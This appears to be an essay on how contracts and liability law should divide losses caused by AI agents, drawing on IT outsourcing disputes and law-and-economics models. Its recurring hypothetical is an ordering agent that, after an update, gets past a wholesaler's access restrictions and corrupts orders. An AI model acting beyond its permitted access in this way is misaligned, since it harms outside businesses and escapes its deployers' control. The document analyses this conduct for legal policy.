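In December 2007 the Australian state of Queensland hired IBM to provide shared IT systems for its departments for A$98 million. The most urgent was a new payroll system for the health department, which IBM was to deliver by July 2008. *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013) reports that by October 2008 IBM had met none of the performance criteria and forecast a total cost of A$181 million. The state cut the contract back to the health payroll system. Repeated changes followed, and Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster* reports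 that the price of that system alone rose from A$6.2 million to A$25.7 million.

The payroll system went live in March 2010 after ten failed attempts. It paid thousands of nurses too much or too little. About 1,000 employees had to process data by hand each fortnight, and the estimated cost over the next eight years was A$1.2 billion.

The state sent IBM formal notices in May and June 2010 that could have led to termination. In September it settled instead, releasing IBM from its claims in return for repairs to 35 defects. Anna Bligh, then premier, told the inquiry that she found it unthinkable to endanger the repairs while employees were struggling to pay for groceries. Officials feared that IBM would walk away if the state sued. An IBM executive had said in 2009 that the company would stop work if a legal dispute arose, although the contract prohibited using threats to withdraw staff as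 leverage.

Chesterman considered the danger small. IBM would have damaged its reputation by abandoning a payroll, and it was obliged to help with a handover. The consultants KPMG had advised the state to secure or replace 22 of IBM's 30 staff on the project before ending the contract, but had not predicted a collapse. The manager who knew the system best thought the state would be better off without IBM. One of the 35 defects was that employees could not save a payslip as a PDF, and nobody had checked how many of the defects affected anyone's pay.

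Chesterman had the benefit of hindsight, and Bligh's priority was reasonable. But the episode is a clear example of hold-up. Officials gave up a potentially huge claim because they believed they could not manage without the supplier, and they did not test that belief.

Queensland sued anyway, alleging that IBM had misled the state about the company's abilities when bidding for the work. On 7 December 2015 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the settlement had released this claim too, according to Level 27 Chambers' *State of Queensland's case against IBM dismissed* (2016). The state recovered nothing and had to pay IBM's legal costs. The only sanction left was a ban on government agencies signing new contracts with IBM, which the government had imposed after the inquiry. The ban lasted 12 years, according to iTnews' *Qld lifts 12-year ban on IBM after $1.25bn payroll failure*. It gave IBM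 a commercial reason to regret the outcome but did not compensate taxpayers.

### Tata v. Disclosure and Barring Service

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) runs background checks on job applicants in England and Wales. In December 2012 it hired Tata Consultancy Services to take over its paper-based process and build a digital one. The project ran late. Tata blamed missing infrastructure and DBS's poor management of another supplier, which hosted the system. DBS blamed Tata's slow software development and testing.

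Tata Consultancy Services claimed about £125 million from the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which at one point claimed more than £100 million in return. The 2023 trial took a full court term and led to a judgment of 824 paragraphs. In the later appeal, *Disclosure and Barring Service v Tata Consultancy Services Limited*, Coulson (2025) notes that DBS had to pay Tata just under £5 million once the sums owed in both directions were offset. The trial judge called Tata's claim "largely unmeritorious" and DBS's "large and unmeritorious", and awarded Tata only 20% of its legal costs. To recover for a delay, Tata had to prove both that DBS had breached the contract and that Tata would otherwise have met the milestone. Gowling WLG's *Exploring The Legal Ramifications Of Delays In IT Projects* (2024) reports that Tata proved both for only one period, worth £2.4 million.

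The parties had agreed on a procedure for delays, but neither followed it. Tata could claim compensation only if it sent a detailed report within five working days of first giving notice of a delay. It missed this deadline, but its claim survived because both sides had long acted as if the deadline no longer applied. The legal rule is *estoppel*, which stops a party from going back on an assumption that the other side has relied on.

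DBS, however, lost its claim to £1.592 million in delay payments because it never issued a report. If Tata was at fault, DBS had to "promptly" issue a report on what was wrong, and "then" it could demand fixed payments for delay. DBS argued that the report was largely redundant, since everyone knew when Tata had missed a milestone. The trial judge replied that a proper report would have told Tata what to fix, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in April 2025. Both outcomes are defensible, but a manager in the middle of the project could hardly have predicted which of the two neglected reports would matter.

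### Clorox v. Cognizant

The most recent of the six disputes is about a mistake by a supplier's staff. Cognizant ran the IT help desk of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. In August 2023 a hacker phoned the desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for a password. Clorox alleges that the staff simply handed it over, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* describes an arrangement that required staff to check the caller's identity in a Clorox system and notify others after any reset. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

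Clorox claims about $380 million from Cognizant. The companies' 2013 agreement capped damages and excluded consequential losses, with exceptions for gross negligence and certain duties about data. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim that Cognizant had deliberately misled Clorox but let most of the case continue. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* adds that the judge treated password handling as a critical security function, not as low-level administration. The ruling decided only that the allegations, if true, could get past the cap, so Clorox still had to prove them.

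### Lessons for AI contracts

A party should give notice when an assumption in the contract fails. IBM had a clause about recessions and did not use it. The deployer's contract with the developer might assume that the ordering agent cannot operate external websites. If an update gives the agent that ability and the deployer's staff deal with it without giving notice, the deployer may lose the right to ask for better terms. The contract should name the person at each company who must send the notice, and it could treat the developer's announcement of the update as notice from both companies.

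A contract should state when small failures together justify ending it. An agent might send 400 wrong orders a year, each costing the retailer $500. No single order would justify ending the contract, and the Indiana case suggests a court could take years to decide whether the combined $200,000 loss does. A clearer clause would let the retailer leave if more than 1% of orders are wrong in each of three consecutive months, even if the deployer has paid compensation for every error.

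**The contract should list the recoverable losses.** The outcomes in Indiana and Soteria depended on which category a loss belonged to. In the ordering-agent case, part of the wholesaler's $4 million is probably lost profit. If the deployer pays it and then claims against the developer, the developer may argue that an exclusion for "loss of profit" applies. The contract should state whether the exclusion covers profits lost by outsiders, and whether the deployer can recover the cost of switching to another model and money wasted on the old one.

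EDS lost the protection of its liability cap because it made one false statement about its own preparation. A developer's salesperson could easily do the same, for example by saying that engineers have tested a model for attempts to bypass access restrictions when they have not. The cap would normally still apply to an honest mistake about what a model will do, because that is not deceit. Developers should check what their sales teams say, and both companies should keep a record of which tests the developer described before signing.

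**A settlement should release only claims from the incident the parties have investigated.** Queensland gave up claims it had not yet investigated. This is a particular danger with AI agents because the harm they cause can go unnoticed for weeks, as the Medicare break-in may have done. The developer and deployer could settle over the wholesaler's corrupted orders without knowing that the agent had also damaged other companies' systems. Before negotiating, the deployer should also find out how long it would take to move to another model.

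Notices should be easy to send. Two large organisations with expert lawyers neglected the reports in the Tata contract. A deployer's software could send an incident notice automatically, with the logs attached, whenever the agent triggers an agreed alarm. The contract should state what a party loses by sending a notice late, and that only a signed document can relax the deadline. Even with that clause, managers should not behave as if the deadline had lapsed, because a court may take their conduct into account.

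**Exceptions to the cap are better defined by events.** An exception for gross negligence is workable when a person hands a password to a stranger. If an AI agent did the same in one call out of 10,000, the customer would probably have to show that the supplier had been grossly careless in testing or supervising it, which is much harder. A customer could instead insist that the cap does not apply whenever the agent resets a password without completing the identity check, which the parties could verify from the logs.

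After a serious incident, the developer should have to keep a working copy of the model version involved, with its instructions and settings, until the parties have resolved every claim. The Indiana dispute outlasted its contract by almost ten years, far longer than the life of a typical AI model. By the time of a trial, the model that corrupted the wholesaler's orders may no longer be in service, and tests on its successor would prove little.

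## Rules that fill the gaps between contracting parties

If the contract doesn't settle a question and the parties don't agree on it later, a court applies default rules, which the parties could usually have replaced with their own terms. They cannot replace a *mandatory rule*, such as the one that stopped EDS from relying on its liability cap after it lied to BSkyB. The rules on negligence and defective products are also mostly mandatory when the injured person is not a party to the contract.

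Before applying a default rule, a court *interprets* the contract by working out what its words require. Suppose the developer in the ordering-agent case promised to "maintain the model's documented functions". The court would have to interpret that promise to decide whether an added ability breaks it. If the contract has no term about updates, the court has nothing to interpret and needs a default rule. In practice the distinction is unclear, because a judge who dislikes the default rule can often find an answer in some general phrase in the contract.

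### What most parties would have wanted

A default rule can copy the term that most parties would have agreed on if negotiating had cost them nothing. This *majoritarian default* saves most parties the expense of drafting the term themselves, and the rest can write a different one.

*The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* (Schwartz and Scott, 2016) shows that the default rule most companies prefer may not be the one that produces the largest total gain. In its example, two-thirds of the pairs of companies in a trade each gain 100 from rule A, and the other third each gain 220 from rule B. For every three pairs, A produces 200 and B produces 220, so B is the better default. If companies can switch rules at a cost of 30 per pair, A becomes the better default, producing 390 against 360 for B, because fewer pairs have to switch.

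Anyone choosing a default for AI losses would need such figures for hospitals, retailers, banks and every other kind of deployer, and would have to revise them as models changed. Schwartz and Scott doubt that the lawyers and professors who draft America's model commercial laws can ever collect this kind of information. They have more faith in the few simple rules that courts developed over centuries and that work in almost any trade. Under one such rule, a party that breaks a sales contract pays the difference between the contract price and the market price.

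### Hadley v. Baxendale

In 1853 the crankshaft of a steam mill in Gloucester broke, and the owners hired carriers to take it to Greenwich as the pattern for a new one. The carriers delivered it several days late, the mill stood idle, and the owners sued for lost profits. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), the court ordered a new trial because the carriers had no reason to know that a delay would stop the mill, since many owners would have had a spare shaft. Common-law courts still use the rule from this case. A party in breach pays for losses that arise in the usual course of things, and for other losses only if they were "in the contemplation of both parties, at the time they made the contract" (quoted in Bebchuk and Shavell, 1991, *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*).

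Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that some defaults should not copy what most parties want. A *penalty default* is a term that the better-informed party dislikes, so that party has to reveal what it knows in order to avoid it. The mill's owners, unlike the carriers, knew what a delay would cost them. They could recover their unusual loss only if they had mentioned it, which gave them a reason to do so. The carriers could then have charged more and taken more care.

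An invented example shows when this works. One shipper in ten would lose $10,000 from a delay, and the others would each lose $1,000. The chance of a delay is 10% with ordinary handling and 2% with special handling, which costs the carrier $300 more. Competition keeps the carrier's charge equal to its handling costs plus the damages it expects to pay. The table shows what each shipper pays beyond the basic cost of carriage, including any expected loss it cannot recover.

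| Shipper and rule | Stays silent | Tells the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| High loss, *Hadley* rule | $1,000 | $500 |
| High loss, full compensation for everyone | $190 | $500 |
| Low loss, *Hadley* rule | $100 | $100 |
| Low loss, full compensation for everyone | $190 | $100 |

Under the *Hadley* rule, a high-loss shipper saves $500 by telling the carrier about its potential loss, and its parcel gets the special handling it needs. Under a rule of full compensation for everyone, that shipper stays silent and the others subsidise it. But the low-loss shippers can now save $90 by accepting a lower limit on damages. If negotiating that limit costs less than $90, they will do it, and the carrier will again be able to tell the two groups apart. Schwartz and Scott use a similar example to argue that lawmakers cannot design penalty defaults without knowing the costs and losses in each trade.

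A shipper with only one carrier to choose from may also keep quiet, because the carrier could use the information to raise its price. A deployer that depends on a single developer has the same reason not to reveal how much its product earns.

### When nobody foresaw the ability

In the ordering-agent case, neither company considered that the agent might operate outside websites. *Hadley* only limits damages after a breach and does not decide who pays for the resulting losses, so the deployer first has to show that the developer broke a promise or a duty.

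If the deployer can show this, much depends on how broadly the court describes the loss. In *Parsons v. Uttley Ingham* (1978), a supplier installed a feed hopper on a pig farm and left its ventilator closed. The nuts inside went mouldy, and 254 pigs died of an infection. The farmer recovered the value of the pigs because illness was a foreseeable result of bad feed, even if this disease was not. By the same reasoning, both companies could foresee that an ordering agent might place wrong orders and harm other traders. If the court instead describes the event as an agent getting past a wholesaler's access restriction, the developer has a better defence.

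*The Achilleas* (2008) also favours the developer. A company that had hired a ship returned it nine days late, which cost the owners about $1.36 million on their next contract. They recovered only about $158,000, partly because people in the shipping trade did not expect such contracts to cover the larger loss. A developer that charges $1 million a year could argue that it never accepted responsibility for a $4 million loss.

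The test depends on what the parties had in mind when they signed. Since the break-ins of 2026, a developer will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent bypassing an access restriction. It can still make that argument about a contract signed in 2024, unless the parties have since renewed it.

### A default for undisclosed capabilities

The rule in *Hadley* encourages customers to disclose unusual losses. The law could similarly encourage AI developers to disclose capabilities by making them bear losses from those they did not disclose, unless the contract provides otherwise.

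Suppose the developer's routine tests have already shown that the updated model can operate outside websites. If the developer tells the deployer, the deployer will restrict the agent's permissions and ask for a lower fee to cover its new costs, which are $50,000 a year for the restrictions and $150,000 in expected losses above the developer's $1 million liability cap. Under the proposed default, the cap protects the developer only for capabilities it has disclosed.

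| Developer's expected yearly cost | Existing cap | Proposed default |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Discloses and lowers the fee by $200,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

With the existing cap, the developer saves $150,000 by staying silent. The proposed default reverses this, so the developer discloses.

The developer would also pay for losses caused by capabilities it had failed to discover, which gives it a reason to look for them. For capabilities that no reasonable test would reveal, the rule only provides insurance, which deployers pay for through higher fees. The rule also gives deployers less reason to restrict the AI's permissions, so a court should reduce the claim of a deployer that neglected ordinary precautions.

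A developer might try to escape the rule by warning that its model "may take unexpected actions on any system it can reach". This warning is so broad that it is useless to the deployer. Whether it works depends on the *altering rules*, Ayres's term in *Regulating Opt-Out* for the conditions that parties must meet to replace a default. For example, the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model law behind most American sales law, implies a warranty that goods are *merchantable*, roughly of ordinary quality. A seller can exclude it with the word "merchantability" or another recognised phrase, such as "with all faults".

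An altering rule for AI would have to be stricter. It could count a warning only if the developer names the ability, states how often and under what conditions it appeared in tests, and explains which permissions would block it. Ayres also discusses "train-and-test" rules, which require a party to show that it understands what it is giving up. Under such a rule, a deployer might have to reproduce the ability on a dummy website before taking on the risk.

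Developers could still bury the important warning among hundreds of others, so they should have to rank abilities by the harm they could do. These requirements make each update more expensive. Ayres accepts extra cost where it prevents mistakes, and would sometimes deliberately make a default hard to opt out of because doing so could hurt third parties. That reasoning applies to agents that can damage other companies' systems.

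The proposal also assumes that the developer knows more than the deployer. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, which favours contracts for dividing foreseeable harm, would likewise require developers to publish basic information about a model's training, reliability, security and test results. Developers do have test records and incident reports from many customers, but OpenAI's staff had records of their own agents' messages and still failed to understand them.

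Deployers know more than developers about an agent's tools and permissions. For example, an agent may be able to pay invoices only because the deployer connected it to a bank account, and the developer may never learn of this. The rule should therefore cover abilities that a model shows with ordinary tools, and leave the deployer responsible for those that depend on tools it supplied. A deployer also should not recover losses caused by an ability it had already seen in its logs. The hardest disputes will be over abilities that appear only when an updated model is used with an unusual tool, since neither company could have found them alone.

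### Do penalty defaults exist?

Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, denies that courts use penalty defaults. *Hadley* is an ambiguous example because most customers lose little from a delay and may prefer cheap carriage to full compensation, so a court that only wanted to give most customers the terms they prefer could have chosen the same rule. Ayres replied with dozens of applications of penalty defaults from scholarship and the law. This dispute is about the purpose of existing rules, so a legislature could adopt the AI default whichever side is right.

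The economic case for penalty defaults is also contested. Maskin asks in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules* whether theory supports them, and Ayres reads his answer as no. Schwartz and Scott point out that parties can sometimes get the information themselves. A carrier could promise full compensation and give a small discount to customers who declare what a delay would cost them. Similarly, a large deployer could pay a little more to a developer that answers a list of questions about its model. But the deployer has to know which questions to ask, and small deployers that accept standard terms online rarely have the chance to ask.

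### Should courts complete commercial contracts?

In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, Schwartz and Scott (2003) argue that lawmakers should supply very few default rules for contracts between companies. Their argument does not cover consumers or the smallest businesses.

They argue that a good default rule must deal with only a few possible events, be simple, and suit many kinds of company. Even a rule excusing a seller whose factory burns down is more complicated than it seems, because the fire might have been preventable, or the seller might still be able to supply some of its customers. Writing a rule for every variation would take a lot of work, so lawmakers fall back on standards such as "reasonable".

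Schwartz and Scott see two problems with these standards. The word "reasonable" tells a company little about what quality to deliver, and a party that regrets its deal can exploit the vagueness. When the market price falls, for instance, a buyer has an incentive to complain that the goods are unfit. Companies could also write "reasonable" into a contract themselves at almost no cost, so Schwartz and Scott infer that those that leave it out did not want it. As evidence, they note that companies routinely disclaim the UCC's implied warranty and replace its rules on unforeseen events with their own clauses.

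Ayres suggested that a vague standard becomes more precise as courts apply it. Schwartz and Scott answer that courts cannot build precedents if companies keep opting out. This is a good answer for established trades, but the evidence from disclaimers is less convincing for AI, because deployers mostly accept terms that the developer wrote. A disclaimer may show only what the developer wanted, unless deployers compare terms closely enough to make developers compete on them.

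Silence is also poor evidence that the parties rejected a rule if neither of them had imagined the event. Schwartz and Scott expect companies to renegotiate when circumstances change, but renegotiation comes too late once an accident has happened. They also leave other branches of law to deal with harm to third parties, but the terms between a developer and a deployer affect how much care both take to protect outsiders.

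Their argument is strongest against a detailed code of AI contract terms, which could be out of date by the time the next model is released. It is weaker against a single rule on undisclosed capabilities, because thousands of deployers use the same model and, though they differ greatly, need much of the same information about it.

### How existing rules would treat the deployer's claim

Suppose the deployer has paid the wholesaler $4 million and wants to recover as much of it as possible from the developer. It could first claim breach of an implied warranty. Under the UCC, a merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes, and English law similarly requires satisfactory quality. The deployer could argue that a model that gets past access restrictions is unfit for business use. But this claim will probably fail, because it is doubtful in both countries whether access to a model over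 the internet counts as goods, and developers' standard terms usually disclaim such warranties.

A claim that the developer was careless is more promising. In England, a 1982 statute adds an implied promise of reasonable care and skill to business contracts for services, and American courts recognise similar duties for some services. If neither company had taken other precautions, testing the update would have cost $100,000 and prevented $160,000 of expected harm, so a careful developer would have tested it.

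The deployer must usually also prove that testing would more likely than not have prevented the loss. If the deployer did not restrict permissions, testing would have reduced the chance of the accident from 10% to 6%, preventing only 40% of such accidents. If it did restrict them, testing would have reduced the chance from 5% to 2%, preventing 60% of the accidents. A deployer that restricted permissions therefore has a better claim, although evidence about the particular accident could change the result. Even if the deployer wins, the cap limits its recovery to $1 million.

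American law implies a duty of good faith into every contract. English law has no such general duty, but judges have implied one into some long-term contracts. In *Yam Seng v. International Trade Corporation* (2013), a supplier gave its distributor false information. The judge, George Leggatt, implied a duty of honesty and suggested that long-term contracts that depend on cooperation may also require the parties to share information.

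*Bates v. Post Office* (2019) is closer to AI because it concerned a computer system that one party could not inspect. The Post Office made the people who ran its branches pay for shortfalls that appeared in that system, Horizon. The judge, Peter Fraser, held that their contracts carried a duty of good faith and that the Post Office must not conceal known faults in Horizon.

These cases would help the deployer if the developer knew about the new ability and hid it, but not if the developer honestly did not know. An English court might also refuse to imply the duty into a standard licence between companies that never meet or plan together. It will not imply a term that contradicts the written contract.

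The developer might argue that the unexpected ability excuses it. The law can release a party if an event that both sides assumed would not happen makes performance impossible or, under the UCC, impracticable. This defence should fail because the developer can still supply the model, and because it caused the event by installing the update. Excuse might release the deployer from future licence fees, but it would not move the $4 million loss to the developer.

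Since the cap blocks most of the deployer's recovery, the deployer may do best to challenge the cap. Under England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that contracts on its own standard terms can limit its liability only as far as is reasonable. The computer company ICL supplied St Albans council with faulty software that led the council to set a local tax too low and lose about £1.3 million. In a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 1996, the courts rejected ICL's £100,000 cap, partly because ICL was insured for £50 million.

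English courts are more willing to uphold a cap that two well-advised companies have negotiated. If a court refused to enforce the ordering-agent cap, the deployer could claim the whole $4 million, but it would still have to prove the developer's breach. American courts can refuse to enforce an *unconscionable* (grossly unfair) term, but they rarely do so to protect a company. A Californian developer can usually avoid the English statute by choosing Californian law in its contract.

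## Dividing liability when outsiders are harmed

The deployer can reclaim money from the developer only if it has already paid the wholesaler. Tort law determines whether the wholesaler can make the deployer, the developer, or both pay. According to a famous argument in economics, this choice may not matter, because the deployer and developer can shift the cost between them by contract.

### Coase's argument and its conditions

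In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase discussed a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and destroy crops. If a fence costs less than the crops it would save, a cattle-raiser who has to pay for the damage will build one. If the cattle-raiser owes nothing, the farmer will pay for the fence. As *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* explains, Coase showed that both rules lead to the same use of resources if bargaining costs nothing. The rule still affects who ends up richer.

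Suppose the law makes the deployer pay the wholesaler's full $4 million. The deployer restricts the agent's permissions and is then willing to pay the developer up to $120,000 a year for testing, which costs the developer $100,000. If the law makes the developer pay instead, the developer tests the model and is willing to pay the deployer up to $160,000 to restrict permissions, which costs the deployer $50,000. Either way, both companies take precautions, and the total cost of precautions and expected harm is $230,000 a year.

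This result depends on several conditions:

1. The law is clear about who pays if the companies agree on nothing.
2. Both companies know the risk and how much each precaution reduces it.
3. Each company can check that the other has taken the promised precaution, and can enforce the promise.
4. Bargaining costs less than the companies gain from it.
5. The companies together pay for all the harm they cause.

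Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, accept that parties could divide AI risk well if they were fully informed and could bargain without friction. But the companies in an AI supply chain know different amounts about the system, and some victims have no contract with any of them.

The cost of bargaining alone makes it important which company the law holds liable. Suppose negotiating would cost the companies $50,000. If the deployer is liable, a deal would reduce the yearly total only from $250,000 to $230,000, so they don't negotiate. If the developer is liable, a deal would reduce the total from $340,000 to $230,000, so they negotiate, and the total including negotiations is $280,000. Making the deployer liable therefore saves $30,000.

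The fifth condition matters most for outsiders, because bargaining between the companies can protect them only if they have a legal claim. Without one, the wholesaler would have to pay the companies to be careful. That would be worthwhile in principle, since precautions costing $150,000 reduce the expected harm by $320,000, but the victim could be any of thousands of businesses. Few of them know the agent exists, and each would prefer the others to pay.

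Coase rejected the assumption of costless bargaining as unrealistic and urged economists to compare how different arrangements work in practice.

### The cheapest cost avoider

If the companies may fail to reach a deal, the law can place the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the *cheapest cost avoider*. Li and colleagues report that in 2019 an expert group advising the EU adopted the idea for new technologies, recommending that losses fall on the party that can avoid or insure against them most cheaply.

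In the ordering-agent case that party is the deployer, which can spend $50,000 to prevent $200,000 of expected harm, a net saving of $150,000. The developer would spend $100,000 to prevent $160,000, a net saving of $60,000. Making the deployer liable leads it to restrict permissions and brings the total cost to $250,000, only $20,000 above the minimum.

The answer can change if many deployers use the same model. Suppose 20 deployers face the same risk and a single test of the model protects them all. The test saves $3.1 million a year after its cost, while restricting permissions at all 20 saves $3 million. The developer is then the cheapest cost avoider by a small margin. This favours developer liability for faults that appear with ordinary tools. The argument is weaker for faults that depend on one deployer's unusual tools, because the developer would have to test those separately.

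### Strict liability and negligence

Courts and legislatures must also decide whether the liable company pays for every accident, however careful it was (*strict liability*), or only for those caused by its negligence.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives that the two rules create, assuming that the parties are risk-neutral and that the legal system costs nothing to run. When only the injurer can prevent accidents, both rules lead to the right amount of care. Under strict liability, a company takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, while under negligence it takes the required precautions to avoid paying damages.

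However, negligence and strict liability can lead to different amounts of the risky activity. Suppose an agent earns its deployer $150,000 a year before precautions, and the developer doesn't test the model. Restricting permissions costs $50,000 and leaves $200,000 of expected harm to outsiders. A deployer subject to negligence restricts permissions, keeps $100,000 and continues to run the agent, although the agent does more harm than good. A strictly liable deployer would lose $100,000 a year, so it withdraws the agent.

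Strict liability can also discourage useful activity. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz warn in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2022) that companies may use too little AI when it causes less harm than the alternative but some of its benefits go to others. The advantage of strict liability is that courts don't need to determine how much care was appropriate. Buiten and colleagues therefore prefer it for rare failures that affect many people at once, where the appropriate level of care is especially hard to determine.

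Strict liability has another weakness when the victim could also have prevented the accident. A wholesaler that expects full compensation has less reason to protect its website, so the law can reduce the compensation if the wholesaler neglected ordinary security.

### Solving the ordering-agent case

No fixed split of the wholesaler's loss gets both companies to take care, because the developer would have to bear at least 83% of it and the deployer at least 31%, which adds up to more than 100%. The table shows what happens if each company makes its best choice given what the other does.

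| Developer's share of the loss | Who takes precautions | Yearly cost of precautions and expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 69% | Deployer | $250,000 |
| Between 69% and 75% | One of the two, but either is possible | $250,000 or $340,000 |
| More than 75% | Developer | $340,000 |

An equal split therefore leads to the same precautions as making the deployer pay everything. If a court made the developer pay 80% of the loss because the developer trained the model, the yearly total would rise by $90,000.

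Bengt Holmström proved a more general result about teams in 1982. If the members of a team share everything they produce and nobody can verify how hard each one works, no way of sharing the proceeds gets everyone to put in the right amount of effort. Each member does all of their own extra work but receives only part of the return. Similarly, a company that pays half of a shared loss will stop spending on care once another dollar would prevent less than two dollars of harm.

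Holmström's result applies when people can vary their effort gradually. When precautions are yes-or-no, as in the ordering-agent case, splitting liability can work if the loss is large enough. For a loss of $5 million, both companies would take precautions if the developer's share were anywhere between 67% and 75%. But a court would need to know the probabilities to find that range, and the range would be different for the next accident.

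A negligence rule can lead both parties to take precautions when fixed shares do not. Suppose the developer pays the whole $4 million if it did not test adequately, and otherwise the deployer pays. If the deployer restricts permissions, the developer faces an expected loss of $200,000 without the test, so it spends $100,000 on testing. The deployer then expects to pay for any accident, so it spends $50,000 to restrict permissions and reduces its expected loss by $160,000. The total yearly cost is $230,000, the lowest possible.

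The difficulty is that a court has to decide what testing was adequate. If courts detect fewer than half of skipped tests, the developer is better off skipping them. If courts accept a superficial test costing $20,000, the developer will run that test.

The rule also works in reverse, so that the deployer pays the whole loss if it failed to restrict the agent's permissions and the developer pays otherwise. This has the same effect as a contract that requires the restrictions and leaves the loss with the developer. The reversed rule is probably better for AI agents, because a court can check permission settings much more easily than the quality of a test.

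The $1 million liability cap can make both versions fail. The cap does not bind the wholesaler, but the contract may require the deployer to reimburse the developer for anything it pays above $1 million. Under the first version, skipping the test then costs the developer only $50,000 a year in expected payments, so the developer doesn't run it. The deployer still restricts permissions, and the total rises to $250,000. The cap would have to be at least $2 million under the first version and about $3.3 million under the second to restore the developer's incentive to test.

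The cap is less harmful if one test protects many customers. With 20 deployers, skipping the test would expose the developer to $1 million a year in expected payments even under the cap, so the developer would run it. A deployer therefore has the most reason to negotiate a higher cap if it needs tests that are useful to nobody else.

### When nobody can tell who was careless

Buiten and colleagues analyse two extreme cases. In one, care by either company is enough, and care by both adds nothing. The law can then make one company liable, and if the other can prevent the harm more cheaply, the two can agree to shift the task and the liability to it. In the other case, care by one company is useless without care by the other, as when a self-driving car needs both a reliable sensor and working software. The ordering agent falls between these extremes because each precaution works alone but prevents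 less harm once the other is in place.

Sometimes harm can be prevented only if both companies take care. If each precaution is a yes-or-no choice, splitting liability equally can lead both to take care, but only if each trusts the other to do so. A company that doubts its partner will not pay for a precaution that would achieve nothing on its own. The law can solve this by making a company pay the entire loss unless it can prove that it took care.

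If the developer and the deployer can each vary how much care they take and nobody can verify it, every split of liability leads to too little care. A contract between them doesn't solve this. If a fully liable developer passes part of the loss to the deployer to encourage it to be careful, the developer has less reason to be careful itself. This seriously limits Coase's argument, because companies can bargain effectively about care only if they can check it.

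The remedy is to make the companies pay more in total than the harm cost. In the ordering-agent case, if each had to pay the full $4 million loss after an accident, both would take care. But the wholesaler would receive twice its loss unless the state kept the excess.

Buiten and colleagues also describe a smaller payment based on fault. Let *p\** be the chance of an accident when everyone takes proper care, *p* the actual chance and *X* the harm. After an accident, each company pays

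(*p* − *p\**)/*p* × *X*

If the proper risk is 3%, the actual risk was 5% and the harm is €1 million, each company pays €400,000. A careless company therefore expects to pay 5% of €400,000, or €20,000, which equals the expected harm its carelessness adds. The court needs to know both probabilities but not which company was careless.

The two payments in this example add up to €800,000, which is less than the harm, but this is not always the case. If the developer of the ordering agent skipped the test, the formula would make each company pay $2.4 million, or $4.8 million in total. If both companies had been careful, the wholesaler would receive nothing. The formula is useful for explaining incentives, but I don't expect a court to have reliable figures to put into it.

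### Errors that the buyer cannot see

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study an expert, such as a doctor, who uses AI advice to choose between a safe option and a risky one that might harm a third party. The model works as follows:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in the AI's reliability. The expert cannot observe this investment.
2. The expert decides whether to buy access to the AI.
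3. With probability *r*, the AI bases its advice on sound information and is right. Otherwise its advice is no better than a coin toss, so it is right with probability (1 + *r*)/2 overall.
4. The expert can pay to check the advice, which catches some of the errors but not all.
5. The expert chooses an option. If it causes harm, the expert's reputation suffers, whoever has to pay compensation.

If the expert is liable, they check the advice and choose between the options efficiently. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because it doesn't pay for errors and can't charge more for an improvement that the expert can't see. If the developer is liable for harm caused by following the advice, it invests in reliability, but the expert may become careless.

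In one of De Chiara and colleagues' illustrations, the risky option is worth 4 to the expert and has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20. Their formulas imply that a liable expert would ignore the AI if *r* is below about 14%, check favourable advice if *r* is between that and about 89%, and follow the advice unchecked above that. An expert who isn't liable would never check. Expert liability is better for moderately reliable AI because the checks prevent so much harm. Once the technology available to every developer reaches an *r* of about 65%, developer liability becomes better, because further investment in reliability is worth more than the checks.

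The best rule may therefore change as AI improves. The 65% figure comes from invented values and is not evidence about real systems, but checking by users plausibly becomes less valuable as errors become rarer.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert has checked the advice. This encourages experts to check, sometimes too much, because they may check only to avoid liability. The rule also requires the expert to prove that they checked, and in some cases what they found.

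### Users who overestimate their attention

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) are less favourable to developer liability in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*. In their model, a developer sells a system that handles some situations alone and leaves the rest to its user, as a partly self-driving car does. Harm occurs only when the user has to step in. Users of a more autonomous system step in less often, but they pay less attention and do more harm when they do step in. "Naive" users don't realise this, while "sophisticated" users do.

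They give a numerical example in which 25% of users are naive and each intervention costs the user 40, plus any harm.

| System | Chance that the user must step in | Expected harm if so | Development cost | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Less autonomous | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| More autonomous | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

Society does best if everyone uses the more autonomous system. If users are liable for the harm, the developer prefers to sell the less autonomous one, because it is much cheaper to develop. If the developer is liable and sells to everyone, the more autonomous system becomes more profitable. But the developer can then earn more by raising the price and selling only to sophisticated users, who understand how much harm they might otherwise have to pay for.

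The example is less favourable to developer liability than Obidzinski and Oytana suggest. They calculate that a liable developer would earn 1 by selling the more autonomous system to everyone and 2 by selling it only to sophisticated users. By the same method, it would earn 5.5 by selling the *less* autonomous system to sophisticated users at a high price. With these numbers, making the developer liable would leave a quarter of users without the system and would not improve it.

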